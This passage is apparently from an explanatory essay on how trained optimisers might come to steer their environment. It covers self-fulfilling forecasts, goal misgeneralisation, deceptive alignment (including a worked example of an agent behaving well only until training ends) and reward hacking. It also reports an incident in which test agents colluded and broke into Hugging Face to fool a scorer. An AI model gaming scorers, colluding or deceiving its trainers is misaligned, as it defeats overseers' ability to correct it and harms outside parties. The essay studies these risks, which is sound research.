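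Byrnes supposed that the learner considers several ways the text could continue and picks the most coherent one. Suppose it gives "pyrite" a probability of 60% and "hematite" 40%. Articles about pyrite are confusing, so it considers 100 of them equally likely. Articles about hematite are clear, so it considers only two, also equally likely. Each complete text about pyrite then has a probability of 0.6%, and each one about hematite has 20%. If the learner looks for the single most probable text, it will answer "hematite" because the article that follows is more predictable, even though it considers "pyrite" the likelier answer.

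A commenter called interstice replied that designers can avoid this by drawing the answer at random from the learner's probabilities. The learner would then answer "pyrite" 60% of the time, however confusing the articles were. Byrnes agreed, but he expected practical systems to rely on rules of thumb that don't keep the probabilities consistent. If a learner assigns X a high probability and Y a low one, and then learns that X causes Y, it should raise its probability for Y. It might instead lower its probability for X, as people often do, and so avoid answers whose consequences it rates as improbable.

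Interstice also argued that gradient descent would discourage the plea for zeros. When the learner makes this false prediction, its loss goes up, and gradient descent adjusts the parameters to make the prediction less likely. The easy zeros come later, and ordinary training gives the plea no credit for them. Byrnes replied that the behaviour might appear anyway, as a side effect of habits that training does reward, such as looking for patterns everywhere and considering the wider context of a word. Another commenter, who wasn't convinced that training would encourage strategic behaviour, noted that a system that learns only to predict the next word from the previous ones gains nothing by considering the future, although one that fills in blanks might. Byrnes labelled the post brainstorming, and nobody in the exchange reported an experiment in which a learner behaved this way.

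### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

Forecasts that influence their own accuracy are easier to study with numbers. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the actual probability of a run becomes

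f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, which means it is accurate once readers have reacted to it. This example has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%.

Suppose the newspaper issues the same forecast in many similar cases, counts how often a run follows, and uses that frequency as its next forecast. If it starts at 50%, runs follow 47.6% of the time, so its next forecast is 47.6%. The one after that is 44.6%, and the forecasts eventually settle at 10%. If it starts at 70%, the forecasts rise to 71.8%, then 73.8%, and eventually settle at 90%. At each step, the newspaper only adjusts its forecast to match what has already happened. The starting forecast determines whether it ends up in a calm town or a panicking one, and its procedure doesn't compare the two.

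Now suppose the AI knows how readers will react and chooses the forecast with the highest expected score. One common rule is the quadratic score, which is twice the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of both probabilities. If forecasts had no influence, a forecaster would maximise this score by giving its honest opinion. Here the scores are:

| Forecast of a run | Actual probability after the forecast | Expected score |
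|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The highest-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. It exaggerates the danger, but it frightens enough people to make a run very likely, and confident forecasts that mostly come true score well. If we allow only the three accurate forecasts, 10% and 90% tie, and 60% scores much lower because its outcome is uncertain. So this AI pushes the town towards being predictable, regardless of whether people keep their savings.

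Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which honest forecasts score best in expectation when forecasts don't influence the outcome, there are situations where the best-scoring forecast isn't a fixed point. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. With only two outcomes, it is possible to design a rule that keeps the error as small as desired, but such a rule makes accuracy matter vastly more at some probabilities than at others, and it still favours some fixed points over others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can keep the error arbitrarily small in general.

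They also found that several procedures, including repeated gradient descent, reach fixed points under suitable conditions without choosing among them to get a higher score. These procedures treat the outcomes as given while improving the forecast, as the newspaper did when it counted runs. An AI trained this way could be safer, because it isn't aiming at any particular fixed point. But the result can still be bad, since an honest forecast of 90% ruins the bank just as a dishonest one would.

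### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's 2019 story about a fictional forecasting machine, the Predict-O-Matic, led to a debate about whether a trained predictor would look for fixed points. John_Maxwell (2019) argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that it wouldn't by default. He expected the machine to model itself like any other object, with no special awareness that the object was itself. It also couldn't take its own forecast into account, because it would still be working it out.

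Evan Hubinger disagreed because he thought training favours simple models. He argued that a predictor with enough data about itself would need some model of its own behaviour, and that reusing its existing prediction machinery would be simpler than storing a second description. John_Maxwell answered that a program doesn't automatically have knowledge of its own code, any more than people understand neuroscience because they have brains.

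The follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes how the machine could find a fixed point without recognising itself. Suppose it has learned that a device called the Predict-O-Matic is always right. While forecasting, it calculates that if the device predicts X, something else, X′, will happen. That would make the device wrong, so the machine changes the prediction to X′ and checks again, repeating this until the prediction and the outcome agree.

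Lukas Finnveden thought that the training data mattered more than self-awareness. If the machine's forecasts affect the data that training scores them against, training will tend to select a model that finds fixed points, because its forecasts come true. He agreed that the machine probably won't behave like this if developers train it only on data it can't affect and then freeze its parameters.

Demski added that a fixed point can be reached without anyone looking for one. A person might often ask the machine what they are going to do next and tend to follow its answer. The machine learns from their behaviour, which becomes more regular, and it especially picks up the predictions that work best as suggestions. Together, the machine and the person then carry out an optimisation that neither performs alone. He thought this made it harder to distinguish finding a fixed point by accident from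 searching for one, particularly if the machine learns to anticipate where the process is heading.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether simple learners would change their own inputs to get better results. It calls an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there, and "revealed" if the learner would come to act on it, given enough capacity and training. The experiments use very small environments where a learner that could respond to the incentive almost certainly would.

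In one, the learner has to predict two random numbers that are zero on average. Suppose both have a variance of 1. Guessing the average, zero, for each gives an expected squared error of 2 per step. But if the learner's guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. A learner that always guesses slightly more than 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its error on that number and removes its error on the first, so its total falls to about 1.25.

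Ordinary gradient descent almost never learned the trick, so it passed this test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to make high guesses had lower errors later, so the procedure copied them. With large populations, the trick often became dominant, even though the measure of error hadn't changed.

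The other test was a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by half a point but lowers the reward on the next move by a full point. The researchers set the discount to zero, so the learner was supposed to maximise only the present reward and therefore to defect. Adding population-based training often led it to cooperate instead.

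Q-learning, the method the corridor agent used, sometimes failed even without the extra layer. In three of the five runs that the researchers show, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. This happens because a learner mostly repeats its last move, so it mostly experiences defecting after a defection, which earns −½, and cooperating after cooperation, which earns 0. The learner therefore rates cooperation about as high as defection, or higher. Its cooperation raises its later rewards even though it doesn't represent the future, so nobody would find this kind of steering by looking for a plan.

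The researchers also simulated a news site where a small network predicts which articles people will click. The simulated users are designed to become more interested in topics they see, and to visit more or less often depending on how much they like the top article. Population-based training made the network more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, it caused more change when the network was more than 60% accurate and less change below that. So the network's ability mattered, but only after a change in the training procedure had revealed the incentive.

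Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investments would benefit whichever learner came next. In both small tests, this reduced the bad behaviour to near its original level in most settings, but it didn't work well on the simulated news site. These environments are tiny and the researchers built the incentives into them, so we can't use them to estimate how often the problem occurs in real products. But the results show that removing foresight from a learner's objective may not be enough to stop it from steering.

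### Changing the solver from outside

Hubinger agreed with Skalse that a narrow optimiser won't generally rewrite itself into a system that steers its environment. But he suggested that a training procedure such as gradient descent can make the change from outside, and he thought it very likely that training would often produce a narrow optimiser first and a steering system later. He believed that older discussions of "optimization daemons", an earlier name for mesa-optimisers, had often become confused because people overlooked this.

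Suppose the delivery company first trains its route planner, a neural network, to print short routes from a map. The network learns to search the map, and its output affects nothing that training measures. The company then lets it message customers and continues training it, rewarding it for every parcel that arrives in the agreed time slot. Finding quicker roads raises the reward, but so does persuading customers to accept later slots. Gradient descent will strengthen whatever raises the reward, and the network's existing skill at comparing options could become part of a system that manages customers.

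The network didn't have to want or discover anything in the first stage. The second stage added actions that reach people and a reward that depends on how people respond. If the company had only given the network more maps and more training time, its routes would have improved, but nothing in training would have favoured messages to customers. Hubinger's argument therefore doesn't support Bostrom's passage, in which the change happens while the software runs. It gives a different and perhaps more practical explanation for the same outcome, since developers often give an existing model new tools and train it further.

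Hubinger offered no estimate of how often this happens. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues support part of his claim by showing that changing the training procedure can produce steering even when the measure of performance stays the same. But their learners weren't searching for anything to begin with, so the experiments don't show training redirecting a search towards the world.

### How much comes from power alone

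Greater solving power alone is not enough for any of these routes. A search over programs steers only if its designers let it consider actions on the world and score their effects. The SAT solver steers only if somebody encodes the world and a goal in the formula, and somebody or something acts on the answer. For a forecaster, it matters whether people react to the forecasts and whether training or the method of choosing an answer gives credit for those reactions. The route planner changes only because its owners retrain it on a different task.

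The closest case to an exception is Byrnes's worry that a capable learner could work out its own situation. Even if its developers never let its outputs affect its inputs, it might read about AI systems, notice that it resembles them, and conclude that people are probably watching its predictions. Byrnes considered three ways to prevent this. He thought it utterly impossible to remove everything about AI from the training data. He liked the idea of a learner with no information about its own processing, but couldn't say precisely how to build one. He also couldn't see how an overseer would find and delete the relevant knowledge as it formed.

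If he is right, a more capable learner could gain the knowledge that steering requires, and designers would find it hard to prevent this. Something would still have to make the learner choose predictions for their effects. In Byrnes's account, that something is a flaw in how the learner weighs possible futures. A more capable learner might have fewer such flaws, so it isn't clear whether the danger would grow or shrink with ability.

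Greater problem-solving power does make every route more serious once the other ingredients are present. A weak search over programs won't find one that hacks a bank account, and a weak forecaster won't predict what would start a bank run. Greater power also gives people a reason to add the missing ingredients, because a solver that can plan a cure for cancer is much more useful to them if it can also order the chemicals.

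## What does each kind of system do outside its training distribution?

Either kind of optimiser can go wrong without turning into the other kind if it has learned an objective that matches the intended one on its training examples but differs in new situations. A narrow optimiser with such an objective returns bad answers, while an environment-steering system may skilfully bring about the wrong outcome.

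### A maze where every door is red

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate pseudo-alignment with an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The base objective gives it 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, but every door in the training mazes happens to be red. An objective that gives 1 for reaching anything red would therefore give the same score as the base objective in every training maze.

The two objectives lead to different places in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors. The agent might go to a blue door, and if it did so reliably in all such mazes, Hubinger and colleagues would call it robustly aligned. It might go to the red objects, which would show that it was only pseudo-aligned. Or it might wander around and reach neither. An agent that heads for red objects can navigate just as well as one that heads for doors, so more training in mazes with red doors wouldn't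 necessarily correct it.

A training procedure can fail to separate two objectives even when the training data contains enough information to tell them apart. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends only on the lamp. The delay before the reward shows that it depends on the lamp rather than the button press. But the training procedure selects systems by their behaviour, and a system that maximises button presses behaves the same as one that maximises light, because both press the button as often as they can.

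Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect wrong objectives. Many objectives may fit the training data, but only one is right. A wrong objective can also take less computation to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of having children twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation. Designers may penalise slow programs to discourage internal search, but if a search appears anyway, the same penalty makes it more likely to use a substitute for the base objective that takes less computation.

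The obvious remedy is to add blue doors to the training mazes. In general, for every wrong objective that training would reach more easily than the right one, the designers need a situation where the two lead to different behaviour. If we measure how easy an objective is to reach by its length in bits, an objective of 10 bits has about a thousand shorter alternatives, and one of 20 bits has about a million. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that this kind of training would be very difficult for a complicated objective, though not impossible. This count may overstate the difficulty, because one well-chosen situation can rule out many alternatives at once, as a single blue door does for objectives that require redness.

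### A bad route and a determined driver

Pseudo-alignment needs only a narrow optimiser, as Evan Hubinger argued in his reply to *Two senses of "optimizer"*. The maze example alone doesn't show this, because an agent that walks to red objects also steers its position.

The delivery company's distance-minimising route planner is a clearer example. If it only prints routes, it does nothing when the drivers ignore a bad one. A planner that drives the vans itself finds a way round every closed road and keeps minimising distance, even as the parcels arrive increasingly late.

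Both systems have the wrong objective, but the printing planner does nothing beyond producing its output. Its mistakes can still do harm. A program that calculates drug doses, for example, could kill many patients by minimising the wrong quantity. But a pharmacist who notices the mistake can stop using the program, and the program won't do anything to prevent that.

Hubinger and colleagues' cleaning robots show how oddly a steering system can behave outside its training distribution. One robot maximises the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. It cleans well in training, but if it later finds a way to scatter the dust again, it will do so to have more to sweep. Another maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner, and after deployment it starts vacuuming up the soil in a potted plant.

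A third robot's goal is to minimise the amount of matter that exists, and it cleans because it mistakenly believes that removing dirt destroys it. It will stop cleaning when it learns that the dirt still exists. This can happen without any change in its surroundings, so a test in the same room would miss the problem if the testers ran it before the robot corrected its belief.

### The lander that follows three rules

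Matthew Barnett's *Malign generalization without internal search* describes an imaginary spacecraft that flies to a red crater by following three fixed rules. The spacecraft does no search, but it makes the same kind of mistake as the maze agent.

We could say that the craft is mistaken about where the landing pad is, or that its goal is to reach red ground. Barnett thought that both descriptions worked equally well, but that the first could be falsely reassuring. People who are mistaken often correct themselves when they learn more. The craft has located the red ground perfectly, so better information about the ground wouldn't make it turn round.

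One commenter asked why humans had evolved to search if bundles of rules were as good as search in complicated surroundings. This is a fair objection to the idea that a system without search could be as capable as a person, but it doesn't apply to the lander, which needs only enough skill to reach the wrong place. Another commenter mentioned ants, whose simple habits usually work well for the colony but can leave a group marching in a "death spiral".

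Hubinger and colleagues expected a mesa-optimiser to pursue its objective more robustly than other systems in unfamiliar situations, because it calculates its behaviour from the objective. But a planner also has to predict what its actions will lead to, and predictions it learned to make in training may fail elsewhere. Suppose the maze agent has learned to predict that it can walk through red rectangles and nothing else. It will never plan a route through a blue door, even if its objective is to reach doors. A system that doesn't plan might do better if its habits carried over.

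*Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that a malign failure has to use a model's intelligence to do something bad. Gradient descent can make a part of a model intelligent only if that part does something during training. In both kinds of system, a skilful failure therefore has to reuse abilities that the model exercised in training, under different conditions.

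The lander fits this description, since it flies to the crater with the rules it learned for landing pads. The argument is also fairly reassuring about a network that has only ever printed routes. Given an unfamiliar map, the network might print nonsense, but it is unlikely to start persuading drivers, because it never practised persuasion in training. The argument is much less reassuring about a language model, which has learned from text about persuasion, programming and most other human activities, and so has many more abilities that could serve a wrong objective.

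### Coins, keys and a bad guide

In 2022 researchers produced failures of this kind in trained agents. Langosco, Koch and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished them from ordinary failures of ability. If an agent starts playing a game badly when the picture's contrast changes, its abilities haven't carried over to the new situation. In goal misgeneralisation, the abilities do carry over, but the agent uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

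Their best-known example is CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent tended to run past it to the end, still skilfully avoiding enemies. The agent had been rewarded for reaching the coin, but in training, running to the end had always earned the same reward.

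They also ran a version of the maze with red doors. An agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It generally went to the gem, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape. It is hard to say that the agent was wrong, because nothing in its training indicated which was the better substitute for a yellow line.

Langosco and colleagues also built the maze of keys and chests that Barnett had imagined. They trained agents in mazes with more chests than keys, then tested them in mazes with more keys than chests. The agents tended to keep gathering keys after they had enough for every chest.

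The 2019 paper requires the system to search internally. A second team's paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), defines the failure without requiring search or reinforcement learning. Its examples include systems that learn a task from a few demonstrations.

Google DeepMind (2022) described an example that its researchers hadn't set out to create. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert player visited them correctly alongside the agent, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a player that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that player, even though it lost reward by doing so.

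The reward in this example correctly described what the researchers wanted. This distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from specification gaming, in which a system gets a high reward by exploiting a badly specified task.

These experiments confirm that a trained system can keep its abilities while pursuing something other than its base objective. They don't show whether the agents searched, since a habit of running to the right would explain the CoinRun result just as well as a plan to reach the end. We also can't use them to estimate how often the problem will occur elsewhere, because in most of these tests the researchers deliberately chose a training set that didn't distinguish between two goals.

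### Good behaviour that ends with training

In all these examples, the wrong objective leads to good behaviour by coincidence. In deceptive alignment, a system behaves well in training because doing so protects its objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that starts at the bottom left of a grid of nine squares. The base objective is to reach corner A, at the top left, as quickly as possible, while the agent's own objective is to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many runs as possible.

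The agent has five runs, but training can change it only after the first and second. If it makes a wrong move in either of them, training replaces its objective with the base objective, and it goes to A from then on. Suppose the agent knows all this. If it goes to B in the first run, it gets there only once, but if it goes to A in both training runs, its behaviour looks perfect during training and it can go to B in the remaining three.

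Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for deceptive alignment, each of which requires the system to take account of something outside the problem it is solving.

| Condition | What lies beyond the current input |
|---|---|
| The objective extends across changes to the system's parameters | Later runs, possibly with altered parameters |
| The system has a model of the fact that something is selecting it for a base objective, and some model of what that objective is | The training process |
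| The system expects the threat of modification to go away | The end of training, or something the system could do to end it |

The solver that maximises 3x + 2y meets none of these conditions, and neither would a much better solver. The objective gives no value to the answers the solver might return tomorrow, and the problem includes no information about anyone who might change the solver's code.

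Knowing about training isn't enough for deception either. A forecasting system might learn from its data how developers train AI, and even work out that it is being trained itself. But if its objective covered only the present forecast, it would have no reason to sacrifice accuracy now to protect later forecasts. The condition about later runs concerns what the system values, while the other two concern what it knows or expects.

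These conditions support Hubinger's view that deceptive alignment probably needs an environment-steering system, even if its final objective sounds narrow. For example, a planner that aimed to print the shortest routes in as many future runs as possible might print punctual routes during training to avoid being changed.

Whether deception requires a search is less clear. Abram Demski suggests in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that a system that doesn't search could store knowledge of its goal separately from knowledge of the world, and combine the two. Training could then raise the system's score by improving its knowledge of the world, including its knowledge of what training rewards, without correcting a wrong goal.

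If a system became deceptive, training might stop changing its objective, because the system would already be doing what training rewards. But looking for a chance to pursue another objective takes computation that the system could have spent on its task, so training that penalises slow computation might favour an honest system. Hubinger and colleagues couldn't say how large this effect would be, and thought it might be small for complicated tasks.

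### Hiding the end of training

One way to discourage deception would be to prevent the agent from knowing when training ends. Suppose the agent in the grid can't tell which of the five runs it is in, so it goes to B with the same probability, p, each time until training changes it. The average number of visits to B is then

1 − (1 − p)² + 3p(1 − p)².

The first part, 1 − (1 − p)², is the chance that the agent goes to B during training, which it can do only once. The rest is the average number of visits in the last three runs, which it makes only if it has avoided B twice. The total is largest when p is 5/9, or about 0.56, and it is then about 1.13. (Hubinger and colleagues give 0.61 as the best probability, which does almost as well.)

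By this calculation, hiding the end of training reduces the agent's best result from 3 visits to 1.13. The agent would also reveal itself in training about 80% of the time, since its chance of avoiding B twice is only (4/9)², or about 20%. This makes testing considerably more effective, although an agent could still gain by gambling.

Hiding the end of training from an advanced system would be much harder. The real world differs from a simulation, and a deployed system may run for longer than it did in training or keep more memories. An opportunity to get around its programmers could also be a sign that training was over. To remove every detectable difference, a company would have to avoid giving the system any new kind of problem, but it usually wants the system in order to solve new kinds of problems.

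### Does a short horizon confine a system?

If the agent in the grid cared only about the current run, it would go straight to B the first time, and training would correct it. This short-sightedness, which researchers call myopia, therefore removes the reason for deceiving the training process. It makes a wrong objective easier to see, but it doesn't give the system the right one.

How much myopia prevents depends on what counts as the present. Demski's totally myopic question-answerer considers only its present answer, so it doesn't steer anything, even when its answers are bad.

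A system that cares only about the current episode is different, because an episode can contain many actions. In chess, an episode is one game, but for a software agent it could be a week of work with internet access. Even an agent that wanted only a high score for that week might mislead its supervisor, or break into another computer to use it for the rest of the week.

Limiting an objective to one episode therefore restricts when its results can occur, but not where the system will act to achieve them. To confine the system in space as well, its designers would have to limit what its actions can reach, or ensure that its objective gives no credit for effects outside the task. They would also have to check that training had produced the time horizon they intended. Some of the learners that Krueger and colleagues trained only for immediate reward still gave up some of it and got more reward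 later.

### A machine that wants simulated cherries

A system might seem safer if it learned an objective that applied only inside its training environment. Suppose developers train a robot's software in a simulated orchard and reward it for picking cherries. They hope it will learn to pick cherries anywhere, but it learns an objective that counts only simulated ones. After deployment, its objective would not depend on real cherries, or perhaps on anything else in the real world.

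But a simulation runs on real computers. Once the software was in a real orchard, it could get more simulated cherries only if somebody restarted the simulation. It would therefore have a reason to steer the real world, even though its objective would be only about simulated cherries. If it were capable enough, it might try to gain control of the computers, run many copies of the simulation at high speed, and prevent people from switching them off.

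This argument assumes that the system's objective gives value to simulations that aren't running yet, that the system knows simulations run on computers, and that it has some way of reaching those computers. None of this is true of a narrow optimiser that works only on the problem in its input. If nobody gives it a problem, it doesn't look for one. The scenario describes what a certain kind of steering system would do, but doesn't explain how a solver could become one.

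It is also unclear why training would produce such an objective. A network might learn to distinguish training data from other data and to prefer situations that resemble training, but that preference could lead to many behaviours other than restarting the simulation.

Even if the software did value simulated cherries, some versions of its objective would give it no reason to restart the simulation. The software might value only cherries that it picked itself, so a copy's harvest would not count. It might value only cherries in simulations that other people had set up. Or it might be myopic enough to ignore any plan that took more than a few moments.

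An objective in which real and simulated cherries count equally could be harder to detect. At first, picking real cherries would be the easiest way to get them, so the software would do its job well. It might switch to simulated ones if it later became able to take over the computers. Until then, it would behave well because it actually preferred to pick cherries, so testers who looked only for signs of pretence might find nothing.

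### When cheating spreads

Researchers can now study related failures in language models, whose training covers far more than mazes and games. Much of this work concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward by exploiting a fault in the scoring. For example, a model asked to fix a program might make it pass the tests without fixing it. Researchers worry that a model that learns to cheat this way will also behave badly in unrelated situations.

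Training a model on one bad behaviour can lead to broad misbehaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, discussed this effect in a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026) and raised the more hopeful possibility that good behaviour could spread in the same way.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested the effect with reward hacking. Models' scores for misaligned behaviour clearly rose around the time they learned to hack, and there was no such rise in training runs where the model never learned to. On its own this is only a correlation, since the runs where the model learned to hack might have differed in other ways.

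In a further experiment, the researchers gave some models a prompt during training that presented the hacking as aligned behaviour, a technique called inoculation prompting. These models scored much like models that had never learned to hack. So the harm seems to depend partly on what hacking means in the context of training, not only on whether the model learned to do it.

The researchers then tried to teach the same idea by training a model on synthetic documents. Afterwards the model was much more likely to say that reward hacking was compatible with aligned behaviour. It said so under direct questioning, in debate, and in response to prompts designed to change its mind, and it described its own hacks more favourably. But the training didn't prevent the wider misalignment. What a model says about its values may therefore be a poor guide to how its behaviour will generalise.

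*Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context. A model could then seem cured when tested in ordinary conversations but still misbehave when something in the prompt resembled its bad training data.

These experiments are only partly analogous to the red doors. In the maze, one wrong objective explains everything the agent does in the new situation. A language model that becomes worse in many ways might be pursuing a single objective, but it might also have learned a general style of bad behaviour. In terms of Rohin Shah's three levels, the results are good evidence of bad generalisation, weaker evidence of a goal behind it, and even weaker evidence about whether the models search.

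### The scorer and the real company

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with the research group Redwood. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them separate.

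Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some of the test problems were impossible and that the agents looked for ways to make the automated scorer accept false solutions. The agents apparently broke into a real company's systems to learn more about how to pass a test. According to the investigators' report, as quoted in SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026), the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

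This is strong evidence that a system can steer beyond the boundary its developers intended. OpenAI meant the test to be the whole environment, but the agents treated anything their actions could reach as part of it. In this respect they resembled the software in Nick Bostrom's passage about tool AI, which pursues its user's task and ends up interfering with the outside world.

The agents in this incident were already steering systems when the test began, so it doesn't show a narrow optimiser turning into one. They were language models that had been through reinforcement learning on many tasks, and their job in the test was to act on computers. They could already observe the effects of their actions and adjust. Skalse found the change from solving a formal problem to acting on the world unexplained, but in these agents it happened long before the test, because their developers had trained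 them to act.

It is also unclear whether the agents had a different objective from the one their training rewarded. If training rewards whatever a scorer accepts, then a system that tries to fool the scorer may be pursuing the base objective itself, which would be specification gaming and not pseudo-alignment. Alternatively, the agents' objective might have matched the developers' wishes during training and diverged from them only when the problems were impossible. The same behaviour fits both explanations, but they call for different remedies. A better scorer would help with specification gaming, but it would not have helped the DeepMind agent that followed a bad guide, because that agent's reward was already correct.

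The attack also shows that a short horizon might offer little protection, because the agents needed no long-term plan and acted just to pass the current test. In an earlier progress report, published in June, METR (2026) similarly found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

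Mother Jones describes an agent that wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own test. That choice is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. The agents might have had a shared objective, or they might have learned to follow instructions from other agents or to imitate the way people write about teamwork.

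The investigation had to rely on one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, because people couldn't have read all the records in the time available. The investigators didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have. This uncertainty matters more for claims about why the agents acted than for the basic facts of the attack. The agents' written reasoning is useful evidence of their motives, but nobody can read an objective directly from it, as one can from the coefficients of a linear program.
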